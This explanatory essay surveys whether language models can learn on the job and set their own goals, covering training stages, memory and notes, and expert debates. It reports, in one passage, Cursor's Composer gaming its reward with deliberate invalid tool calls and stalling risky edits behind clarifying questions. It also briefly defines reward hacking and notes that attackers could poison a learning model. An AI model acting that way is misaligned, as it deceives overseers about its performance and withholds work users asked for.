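# Can Language Models Learn and Pursue Goals on Their Own, as Humans Do?

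## How language models learn, and what learning and pursuing goals would require

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Given some writing, it calculates which tokens (words or pieces of words) are likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. AI agents also run on them. These are programs that work through a task in many steps by searching the web, editing files or running code.

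Language models are trained on a vast amount of text before anyone uses them. A person who starts a new job, by contrast, finds out what she doesn't know, asks around, tries things, remembers what went wrong, and may spend years working toward a position that nobody told her to want. People disagree about how much of this a language model can do, partly because "learning" and "goals" can each mean several things. Distinguishing those meanings requires some understanding of how a model acquires knowledge.

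### From raw text to a finished model

A model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that set how strongly the units of a neural network connect to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process of correction in which an algorithm responds to the model's mistakes by adjusting the weights so that the model does better. Every stage of training works this way, but the stages differ in where the examples come from and what counts as a mistake.

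Pretraining comes first. The developer gathers text, filters it, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, describe this kind of learning as a search for the weights θ that make the average error smallest. For a language model that reads a collection of N tokens, the average error is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

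Here w_i is the token at position i, and p_θ is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it. The error is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. Training finds θ. People supply everything else, and the formula gives the model no way to select different text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text. In the system card for two related models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that software generates for training.

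Pretraining produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but not much use as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of the desired behaviour, such as questions paired with good answers. The arithmetic is much the same as in pretraining, but the developer has picked the examples for a particular use.

Then comes reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The model makes an attempt, a scoring rule gives it a reward, and the algorithm changes the weights so that actions that earned reward become more likely. The quantity to maximise, as Dupoux and colleagues set it out, is the average over many attempts of the total

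$$r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \cdots + \gamma^T r_T$$

Here r_t is the reward for the action the model takes at step t, T is the last step, and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The model's policy is how it picks an action in each situation, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest average. For an agent repairing a program, the situation might be the code and the error messages so far, an action might be an edit, and the reward might be 1 at the end if the program passes its tests and 0 if it doesn't.

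Reinforcement learning is the training stage that most resembles practice, because the model learns from its own attempts. The company still sets the tasks and decides what earns a reward. The reward can be based on people's preferences among the model's answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or on checking a result, such as the answer to a mathematics problem (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits reinforcement learning with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest assistants. Its characteristic failure is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose.

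At each stage, people choose the material and define success. Dupoux and colleagues call this outsourced learning. They want autonomous learning instead, in which the system decides what to learn, how, and from what data.

### Why the weights stay fixed after release

Developers normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Telling a chatbot that it did well doesn't change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. The company may collect conversations and train a later version on them, but it decides when, and the version in use doesn't change.

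Goedecke, in *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, argues that a developer could keep training a model on users' input with its existing training process. But the model would probably get worse. Training goes wrong often enough that engineers have to watch it and abandon directions that fail, and a network that trains on new material tends to lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Goedecke adds that even fine-tuning a model on a company's code does not reliably give it a working knowledge of that code. The evidence for this last point is thin, consisting of a forum thread and the absence of such products from the market. If true, the point would explain why continued training on users' input has not caught on.

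Safety is another reason to keep a model's weights fixed. Testers examine a fixed model so that their findings apply to the one people will use. Further learning would alter the same weights that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and an attacker could plant harmful lessons in the input for the model to learn. Apart from safety, Goedecke mentions that whatever a model has learned in its weights from six months on one company's code may not carry over to the next model.

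The closest thing to an exception comes from the coding tool Cursor. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of people using it. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens of interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, and tests the result before release. In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the rate at which edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

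Composer also learned some unwanted habits. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. It also began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed both habits and corrected the training. Use therefore changes the model's weights several times a day, but Cursor's staff define success and the company tests each version before releasing it. In early 2026, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, wrote that no AI lab had yet released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use as a brain does.

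### Where a model in use can keep something new

A model's behaviour can change even when its weights are fixed, because its output also depends on its context. The context is the text the model can read at one time, including instructions, past steps and its own notes. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It can save the model's notes to a file and put them back into the context on another day.

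Continual learning means improving throughout use by accumulating experience without losing earlier abilities. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sort the mechanisms behind it into three levels, according to which part of a system's internal state changes with experience. They write z_{s,t} for the state after turn t of session s. The system's answer to an input x is then a draw from the probability distribution p(· | z_{s,t}, x). In a "frozen" system the state never changes, so the distribution depends only on x.

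Suppose a manager asks an agent for a monthly sales report, and the report counts returned goods as sales. She replies that returns must be subtracted from the total. A frozen system won't carry this correction over to her next request.

At the first level, in-context continual learning, her correction stays in the context for the rest of the session. The agent redoes the total, and when she asks for a breakdown by region, it can subtract returns there too. This is in-context learning, which means improving at a task from information in the context, with no change to the weights. When she opens a new session the next morning, the agent makes the same mistake again. In a very long session, the mistake may return sooner. When the context fills up, many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the context with a summary so that the model can continue working, and the summary may leave out her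 remark about returns.

With storage-based continual learning, the second level, the agent keeps the correction overnight. It writes "subtract returns from sales" in a file, the harness loads the file the next morning, and the report comes out right. Commercial products already work this way. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes notes on their preferences and feedback. The correction is stored only as a sentence in a file, so it helps only if the harness retrieves it and the model acts on it, and it is lost if someone deletes the file.

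At the third level, which is parameter-based, the correction changes the model's weights. The agent can then subtract returns the next morning with no note and an empty context. But it might also subtract them for a colleague who wants gross sales, and the update might have disrupted something unrelated. A stored document can simply be deleted, but a change to the weights is hard to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares undoing it to brain surgery.

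This kind of learning is still mostly a research subject. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) describes an experiment by Jiajun Fan and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights had to repair a broken version of itself by adjusting its weights. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026) says that updating weights during use brings back forgetting and instability, and lists lifelong memory without full retraining among the field's central open problems.

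Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude one-off fine-tuning and new releases from the developer, because neither involves continuous, autonomous adaptation to experience. If the manager's complaint ends up in the training data for next year's model, and that model handles returns properly, the developer has built a better model, but her agent has learned nothing. Composer is a borderline case because its updates are nearly continuous, but engineers run every one of them.

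Goedecke does not think notes count as learning, and likens them to the tattoos that the man in the film *Memento* uses to make up for a memory that no longer works. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Continual Learning in Transition*. They treat stored memories, reusable skills and working rules in the harness as places where capability can build up alongside the weights. They require the change to persist, so extra computation spent on a single answer does not count if the system is unchanged afterwards. The disagreement hardly matters for the sales report, because tomorrow's total is either right or wrong. It matters more for knowledge that is hard to put into words, such as an experienced analyst's sense that a figure looks off, which notes may record poorly.

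### Learning versus capability, and choosing a goal versus being given one

An agent that handles returns correctly in its first report is capable, but it has learned nothing from the manager. Learning gain is the improvement due to experience, measured against the same system without that experience or against its own early attempts. A mediocre model can therefore have a larger learning gain than one that excels on an exam. The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* criticizes deployed systems that accumulate logs and documents but are often no better on day 500 than on day one. A more demanding sign of learning is transfer, the use of something learned on one task to do or learn another. The sales agent would show transfer if, after the correction, it also checked whether returns had distorted the profit forecast.

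A similar distinction separates assigned goals from chosen ones. Users often set an agent's goals in plain language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. An agent told to cut a firm's computing bill may decide by itself to look for idle machines first, but that choice still serves the assignment. Choosing a goal in the fuller sense means adopting an aim that no instruction implies.

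Researchers have tried to build systems that learn and pursue goals on their own. Some use intrinsic motivation, a drive to act or explore without outside reward. In reinforcement learning, this means the agent generates its own rewards, for instance from the novelty of what it encounters. An autotelic agent also sets its own goals and learns to reach them. These goals may still count as the agent's own even though a programmer wrote the formula for novelty, since people don't choose their curiosity either. It is more useful to ask whether someone specified the particular aim, and a general drive toward novelty doesn't specify one.

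### Five abilities that tests can separate

Learning and pursuing goals as people do involves at least five abilities, and a system could have some without the others. For example, an agent might keep excellent notes but never try anything unfamiliar, or work for days on an assigned goal without ever having chosen one itself.

The manager wanted her agent to retain experience. A cook who oversalts the soup on Monday uses less salt on Tuesday, and still does so a year later without remembering the soup. Tests of this ability measure whether a learning gain lasts beyond the session. When the learning happens in the weights, they must also measure forgetting and loss of plasticity, the decline in a network's ability to learn new things after much training.

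Exploring means acting to find something out, as when someone who moves into a new flat flips the unlabelled switches to see what they do. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish a system whose surroundings merely react to it from one that chooses its own next input, for example by deciding which tool to use.

People choose their own goals when, for example, they take up the guitar unprompted, drop one piece as too easy, and put another aside as too hard for now. Some artificial agents choose goals based on learning progress, which is how fast their competence at a goal is changing.

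Pursuing a goal also requires keeping to it. A nurse who wants to become a doctor studies in the evenings for years and resumes after every interruption. She would also be right to stop if she no longer had reasons to become a doctor, so persistence alone is a poor measure of how well someone pursues a goal. In agents, the failure to watch for is goal drift, a gradual departure from an assigned goal during a long task.

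The last ability is improving one's own way of learning. For example, a student who finds that rereading her notes doesn't work starts testing herself instead. For language models, engineers do most of this work, developing training recipes by trial and error. Dupoux and colleagues propose automating it with a component they call System M, which would use signals generated inside the system to select data and to switch between learning by observation and learning by action. An agent that revises its own instructions for taking notes already improves how it learns on a small scale, but redesigning the procedure that trains its weights would be a much larger step.

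## The case that models are close to learning for themselves, and the case against

The argument over how close language models are to learning for themselves is mainly about two of these abilities, retaining experience and improving one's own way of learning. Both sides accept that a released model's weights normally stay fixed, but they disagree about how much that matters and how soon it will change.

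Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a technology podcast and writes essays on AI, have done much of the public arguing. In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge, huge problem". He argued that people are valuable at work mostly because they improve with practice and feedback, whereas users can't give a model lasting feedback, so companies can't hand whole jobs over to models. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him.

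### Learning inside a long context

Amodei answered in July 2025, when the host of the Big Technology Podcast (2025) read him Patel's complaint. He first argued that the gap mattered less than Patel thought. Even if Nobel-winning biologists couldn't absorb any new information, he said, ten million of them would still make a lot of breakthroughs.

He also thought the gap would close. Models already learn within their context, and he saw no reason in principle why a context couldn't hold 100 million words, roughly what a person hears in a lifetime. The difficulty is the computing power needed to run such a model. Researchers had also recently regarded reasoning as a fundamental obstacle, but reinforcement learning had overcome it. Amodei concluded that continual learning was probably another problem "that is not as difficult as it seems".

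Progress in reasoning is weak evidence that continual learning will improve in the same way. Reasoning improved quickly in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Scoring an agent's choice of what to remember from a day at work is much harder. Amodei said there was "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would improve this way, but he didn't describe any.

He gave a fuller version in February 2026, in an interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that training on a wide variety of tasks gives a model skills that carry over to tasks it never practised. In-context learning then does what learning on the job does for people, though it is "a little weaker and a little short term". A million tokens of context would take a person days or weeks to read. He said that broad training and in-context learning together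 "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He also saw a good chance that a single model would learn continually on the job within a year or two, but his main argument doesn't depend on that.

Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He said models do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he can't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei replied that a capable enough model would watch the old interviews, study the history of edits, read what viewers wrote and question the staff. He guessed, with odds of about 50/50, that in one to three years Patel would have no preference between a person and an AI with six months in the job.

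Amodei's best evidence came from programming, where he said users of Claude Code rarely complain that the agent lacks a year's experience at their company. Patel objected that programming is unusual because the code records most of what a newcomer has to find out. Amodei took this as support for his view. If the model can get from reading the code what an employee needs six months to pick up, he argued, it has done that learning in its context.

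Patel and Amodei are close to agreeing here. A long context can replace months on the job to the extent that someone has written down what those months would teach. For example, an edit history shows which cuts Patel kept, but it may not show why. Patel also pointed out that people find models worse at using very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to training models on short contexts and then serving them with long ones, which he called an engineering problem.

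### Whether notes count as learning

No context has to hold everything if the agent writes down what matters. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from February 2026, works through an example. Suppose a model has a context of a million tokens, a typical task takes up 500,000 of them, and each task leaves behind 1,000 tokens of notes worth keeping. At ten tasks a day, the notes fill the remaining space after

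$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 500{,}000}{10 \times 1{,}000} = 50 \text{ days}$$

By then the developer has released a better model. It inherits the notes, condenses them, and may have a longer context, which could add another 50 days. The cycle then repeats. Transformer quotes a similar view from Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who wrote that continued scaling would produce something "indistinguishable from how humans do it".

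The arithmetic assumes that 1,000 tokens can capture what a model learned from a task. Patel had questioned this in June 2025 with an analogy to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. However good the instructions become, no student will play well just from reading them.

The analogy fits an editor's sense of timing better than it fits a correction such as "subtract returns from sales". Critics of note-taking draw a related distinction between information and knowledge. An agent that looks up a user's favourite colour in a database is using stored information, whereas someone who has spent years in a field has acquired new concepts and thinks with them.

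Whether notes count as learning depends partly on how learning is defined. De Wynter (2026) argues in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, even though the model relies on its prior knowledge and the examples in its prompt. On this view, experiments are needed to find out how well it works. Experiments can likewise show whether notes produce a learning gain, and whether that gain extends to problems the notes don't mention.

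The size of that gain depends on more than the notes themselves. In *Learning in a world of notes* (November 2026), the startup Engram gave a model a fixed set of good notes and an optimized prompt, then used reinforcement learning to train it to use the notes. This training raised accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points. So part of the value of notes depends on a skill stored in the model's weights, and in this experiment engineers had to train the model to acquire it.

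### The argument from imitation

Some sceptics think that neither notes nor longer contexts could ever be enough, because of how language models come by their abilities. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate what people write. Once its weights are fixed, it can adapt only through its activations, the temporary values it computes while reading its context.
2. A system that learns continually changes its weights, by a particular procedure, over millions of steps.
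3. Activations in a fixed network can't reproduce what millions of such steps would do.
4. So a model can't acquire the ability to learn as people do by imitating people who learn.

Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting with random moves and improving over a million updates. A network like a language model is then trained to predict the program's next move at every stage, and frozen. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm and work out which one the program was running, but training a real network only finds whichever of its possible settings best matches the program's moves. The frozen network may play like a beginner or an expert, but it can't keep improving as the program would.

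The same reasoning explains why a model can sound like someone who has just spent a month studying a new branch of mathematics. Its training data includes writing by many such people. It doesn't follow that the model could do that month of learning itself, let alone spend 20 years building a field that nobody has written about.

The dispute is over step 3. Even sceptics accept that in-context learning can substitute for a few weight updates. Defenders add that it may approximate Bayesian learning, a general method of using evidence to revise beliefs, and so might learn almost anything. Sceptics reply that Bayesian learning can only choose among the hypotheses available to it, and a truly new science may require hypotheses outside that set. Reinforcement learning before release might teach a model to use its context better, but its weights would still be fixed afterwards.

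Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't apply to systems whose weights change in use, such as Cursor's Composer. It also doesn't show that ordinary jobs require millions of steps of learning. A new accountant, for example, mostly needs to learn how one company does things that accountants everywhere understand.

### Methods that exist and await use

If the weights do have to change, the methods for changing them may already exist. That is the suggestion of *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a post from early 2026. An overhang here means a stock of known techniques that developers haven't yet applied at full scale. The post starts from the observation that models have two excellent memories, the weights and the context, with no path from one to the other. It compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones. (People with the condition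 can still improve at physical skills, so the comparison flatters the models.)

The post describes two designs from Google researchers that build such a path. Titans, from the end of 2024, adds a small memory network whose weights change during use. When new input differs sharply from what the memory network predicts, the system adjusts the network slightly to store it, and older contents gradually fade. Hope, from 2025, updates different parts of the model at different rates, so that fast-changing parts take in new material while slow ones preserve the old. The post concludes that general AI may be closer than people expect if these methods scale up and no other major obstacle appears.

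That condition is far from certain to be met. The biggest Titans experiment used a model with 760 million weights, and the biggest version of Hope built from scratch had 1.3 billion. The publication Transformer gives an estimate of a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the Hope work was "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". He wants a system that collects its own training data from new experiences, works out what problem it is trying to solve, and stores the result without overwriting old memories. When asked, Ali Behrouz, the Hope paper's lead author, said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

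Cost is another obstacle. Companies save money by using one set of weights to answer many people at once, which they can't do if each user's model has different weights. A commenter on the post argued that training data is also a problem, because the books and documents models train on contain few records of someone failing, getting feedback and improving. A network with the right design might therefore never learn to use it.

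A later discussion supports the doubters. In September 2026 Patel hosted *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, about AI systems that build better AI systems. One guest was Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten. According to 张's Chinese account, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill said that models start to lose earlier general abilities after hundreds of small updates for a single company or task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of those abilities but adds little new knowledge. Developers can therefore preserve a model's earlier abilities or teach it a lot, but the overhang argument needs a method that does both.

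### Why companies still teach skills one at a time

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* poses a dilemma for people who think human-like learning is near. AI companies spend heavily on practice environments that teach models particular skills, such as navigating a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel notes that people don't have to rehearse every program they might one day use. He argues that training models this way is pointless if they will soon direct their own learning on the job, and that if they won't, artificial general intelligence (AGI) is not imminent. By AGI he means something like AI that could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

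When Patel put the point to him in February, Amodei answered that Anthropic builds these environments to give the model enough variety to generalize, not to cover every skill. He had seen variety have this effect before. GPT-1 generalized poorly after training on a narrow range of fiction, but GPT-2 did much better after training on a broad sample of the internet.

The dilemma also leaves out timing. A company that expects self-directed learning in three years still has good reason to teach its model Excel today, because customers will pay for it in the meantime. The spending is good evidence that no company has a human-like learner now, but we can't infer much from it about when one will arrive.

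A story in the same essay makes a better case. A biologist told Patel and an AI researcher that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said this was a textbook problem and they could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because nobody will build a training program for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, then another for the next small task. The biologist's employer doesn't have to, because she learns such things as she works.

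*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* gives the usual reason to doubt that work like the biologist's needs human-like learning, which is that aircraft fly without flapping their wings. She might show a model fifty labelled dots and get good answers from in-context learning alone. But Patel claims that a job consists of a hundred such judgements a day, and that they change from one day to the next. Someone would have to notice each one, assemble the examples and check the results. The agent has taken over the job only if it can do all this itself, in which case it doesn't much matter whether its weights change.

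### Learning that never stops

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding modern reinforcement learning, finds the term "continual learning" odd. "All learning is continual," he says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026). Sutton and Javed, his former student, left the startup Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*. Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

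In the Sequoia interview that August, they based their case on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or any simulation of it. An agent's knowledge is therefore an approximation that will be wrong somewhere and must change as the agent acts. They argue that a dataset assembled in advance can't provide the needed corrections, and neither can synthetic data, because somebody has to decide what to generate and a simulation leaves out nearly everything. They conclude that an intelligent agent has to learn constantly from its own experience. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. He also considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", using ideas from an algorithm he and his colleagues developed.

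The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix ... is 'a big mistake'* (2026) points out that the objection to synthetic data is weakest in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. It also cites Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who has said that language models are less like animals raised on experience than like ghosts distilled from human writing. Karpathy considers improving them a legitimate path of its own.

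The reasoning also has a gap. If the world is too big to know in advance, an agent must keep updating, but it doesn't follow that the updates must go into its weights. An agent with fixed weights that revises its notes every evening is also correcting its picture of the world. To rule this out, Sutton and Javed must also show that notes can't hold the kind of thing experience teaches, and the imitation argument is one attempt to show this. Their own alternative is still a plan. Oak Lab hopes to build, within five to ten years, a trillion-parameter mind that never stops learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

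### Leaving the problem to AI researchers that are themselves AIs

Someone could accept most of these objections and still expect rapid change. Models improve fastest at work that a program can check, and much AI research is like that. So models may soon match the best human AI researchers, and a very large number of them could then invent the missing learning methods.

In *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's learning abilities could solve a problem that has defeated people for the better part of a century. He called this the "automated Ilya" argument, after Ilya Sutskever, and compared it to the joke about the business that loses money on every sale but will make it up in volume.

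The argument behind the joke is weak. A system without human-like learning could in principle discover how to produce it, just as engineers who couldn't fly built aircraft, provided it can run experiments and tell which ones worked. Patel has since changed his mind. In November 2026 he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is only a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. As evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, he cites an assessment by METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic.

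Lambert (2026) had already disputed this in October, in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that models will become superhuman at the engineering side of AI, which will make experiments far easier. But he doesn't think easier experiments "will make our models dramatically different in nature", and a model that learns from its own experience would be different in nature.

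The guests in the September debate thought the difficulty lay in choosing goals. According to 张, O'Neill distinguished research that optimizes a known measure from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the aim beforehand. His example was the origin of GPT. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to predict the next token in large amounts of text, without basing that choice on any existing score. Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, said a self-improving system would have to propose a goal, pursue it, judge the result and then propose another goal, and keep doing this for a long time without going off course.

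Continual learning is also hard to research automatically because results can take a long time to measure. A program can check a proof in minutes, but it may take six months to find out whether an agent is still improving after six months at work. Researchers could shorten the wait with simulated jobs, if what works in a simulation also works in an office.

### What would count against each side, and who changed their mind

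In the July 2025 interview, Amodei put the chance that models would stop improving within two years at 20 to 25%, and said that if they did, everything he was saying would seem "totally silly". His guess about the video editor is a more direct test of his views on learning. It will have been wrong if Patel still prefers the experienced human in early 2029, though Amodei gave it only slightly better than even odds. His colleague Sholto Douglas made a bolder prediction, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. In late November, Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) still described basic learning abilities as missing.

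In a December 2025 essay, Patel estimated that human-level continual learning was another five to ten years away. A model that learned his editors' job by 2028, without special training for it, would refute that. The overhang argument will look weak if developers build systems like Titans and Hope at full size and the benefits disappear. The imitation argument is unusually easy to test, because its proponents predict that a model with fixed weights, given a textbook on a science wholly unlike anything in its training data, couldn't criticize the field or add to it. A model that did either would seriously weaken the third step of their argument. Sutton and Javed's case would be weaker if an agent with fixed weights and good notes kept up for years with a job that kept changing.

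Neither Amodei's position nor Sutton's changed much between July 2025 and February 2026, although Sutton left one company and founded another to pursue his. The Next Web traces Sutton's thesis to a paper he wrote with David Silver in April 2025.

Patel changed his mind only about the timing. Earlier in 2026, he writes, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027, because AI would be doing the AI research. He still says that current models are less productive because they can't learn on the job, and that people who think a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work are "totally wrong".

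## Comparing a language model with a developing child

Many of these arguments compare a model with a person who is starting out. The most favourable comparison is with a bright teenager in her first job. She has been to school and has good general knowledge, but she has never dealt with a customer or closed a month's accounts. Her employer corrects her for a few months, and she becomes competent. A language model has already read more about accounting than she ever will. If pretraining corresponds to her schooling, the model may also need only time on the job.

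Ilya Sutskever used a similar image in November 2025, in an interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*, but for a system that nobody has built yet. He imagined a "superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", who doesn't know much and learns to be a programmer or a doctor by working as one. He said people aren't AGIs either, because each of us lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning.

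Sutskever's teenager learns very well but knows little, and today's models are closer to the opposite. He said a real 15-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but knows it "much more deeply". He compared two competitive programming students. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are more like the first.

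He also discussed a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. Nobody scores each turn of the wheel, but she can tell immediately how badly she is driving. Sutskever credits this to her value function, the reinforcement learning term for an estimate of how well a task is going before it is finished. Without one, a model that takes thousands of steps toward a solution learns nothing until it finishes and receives a grade. He suspects that emotions partly serve as a value function in people, and recalled reading about a man who lost his emotions through brain damage. The man could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose his socks. This is only an anecdote, but it points to an assumption in the teenager comparison, that the new employee arrives wanting to do well and able to notice when she hasn't.

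### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues describe a toddler with a new toy, who may shake it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions, or pause and imagine what else it could do. She switches between these ways of learning on her own, whereas engineers put a language model through each kind of learning in a separate stage, in an order they fix beforehand.

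Learning from observation is what Dupoux and colleagues call System A. At six months, babies can tell individual monkeys apart by their faces as well as individual people. By nine months they have specialized in human faces and lost much of this ability with monkeys. They seem to have picked up the patterns in what they saw. In symbols, System A looks for the weights

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

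Here x is a sample from a body of data D. A rule divides it into an input, x_in, and a target, x_tar. The learner applies the function f_θ to the input, and L measures how far the result is from the target. In pretraining, the target is the next token. For a baby, the input might be a ball rolling behind a screen, and the target might be what comes out the other side.

System B is learning from action. Babies don't learn to walk by imitating adults. They roll, crawl, stand up and fall over until something works. System B looks for the policy π that maximizes

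$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma\, r_1 + \cdots + \gamma^T r_T\big], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s_t), \quad s_{t+1} \sim M(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The expression on the left is the average discounted reward, as in all reinforcement learning. The expressions on the right describe where the learner's experience comes from. In state s_t, the policy picks an action a_t, and the world's dynamics, M, produce the next state. So the learner's actions affect what it encounters next, which isn't true of System A.

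Each system has weaknesses that the other can reduce. System A cannot choose its data, and it struggles to tell causes from coincidences because it only observes. System B needs an enormous number of attempts and a well-defined reward. If System A learns to predict the results of actions, System B can use those predictions to plan instead of trying actions at random. System A can also reward System B for reaching situations that System A predicts badly, which is a form of curiosity. In return, System B can turn the head or move the hands to collect more useful data for System A.

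System M (a different M from the one in the formula) controls which system runs and what it learns from. Dupoux and colleagues describe it as a policy, π(a^m | s^m), that turns signals about the learner's internal condition into instructions. The signals could include uncertainty, pain, or a built-in response to a face looking straight at the child. An instruction could be to start learning from a stream of input, or to replay a memory during rest. Suppose a girl can't open a box by pulling the lid. Her predictions keep failing, so System M directs her attention to her brother, who can open it. She learns from watching him, using System A, and then System M switches back to System B so she can try again.

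Dupoux and colleagues propose that System M should stay fixed for the learner's whole life, as an inheritance from evolution. They admit that this may seem extreme, since people learn how to study at school, but they argue that a fixed controller could support learning from instruction too. To find a good one, they would imitate evolution. Let φ stand for an agent's genes, which set its starting state. Each generation then solves

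$$\phi_{\text{next}} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; F\big((A_0, B_0), (A_1, B_1), \ldots, (A_K, B_K)\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad (A_0, B_0, M) = \text{Init}(\phi), \qquad (A_{i+1}, B_{i+1}) = \text{Update}(A_i, B_i;\; M, \text{Env})$$

In the inner loop, System M directs Systems A and B as they learn from an environment, Env, through K updates. In the outer loop, a fitness function F scores the entire life (lower is better), and the genes change to improve the score. People would design only the fitness function and the environments.

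The outer loop is hard to run because it counts a whole life as a single data point. Dupoux and colleagues estimate that it would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. A million lives of a million data points each would total a trillion, which is fewer than the tokens in a current pretraining run. But a million data points would be a very short life for anything like a child, and the simulated world would have to be realistic while running faster than real time.

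They conclude that we are "probably decades away" from fully autonomous learning systems with a broad scope. They have not built such a system and give no calculation for this estimate. A month earlier, Amodei saw a good chance of a model that learns continually on the job within a year or two. The two forecasts are compatible, because an agent could learn a video editor's job from feedback without deciding what to study. Patel's more recent view that AI systems will soon match the best human researchers is a bigger challenge to the estimate of decades, because those systems could also work on autonomous learning.

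Another objection is that a brain-like design may be unnecessary. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* points out that researchers have proposed many learning rules modelled on biology, but none has beaten backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust a network's weights. It also argues that human brains look like scaled-up primate brains, with no sign of a special new feature. It proposes instead to train extremely large networks on small, diverse, carefully filtered datasets, changing the weights in unusually large steps. This plan is also speculative, but it would be easier to test than simulated evolution.

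### How much language each one gets

Children learn from far less language than models do. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, cite an estimate that a child has heard about 50 million words by the age of five, when several studies find that children process grammar much as adults do. Anthropic reports more than 10 trillion tokens for Claude Opus 5. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, the ratio is

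$$\frac{10{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.75}{50{,}000{,}000} = 150{,}000$$

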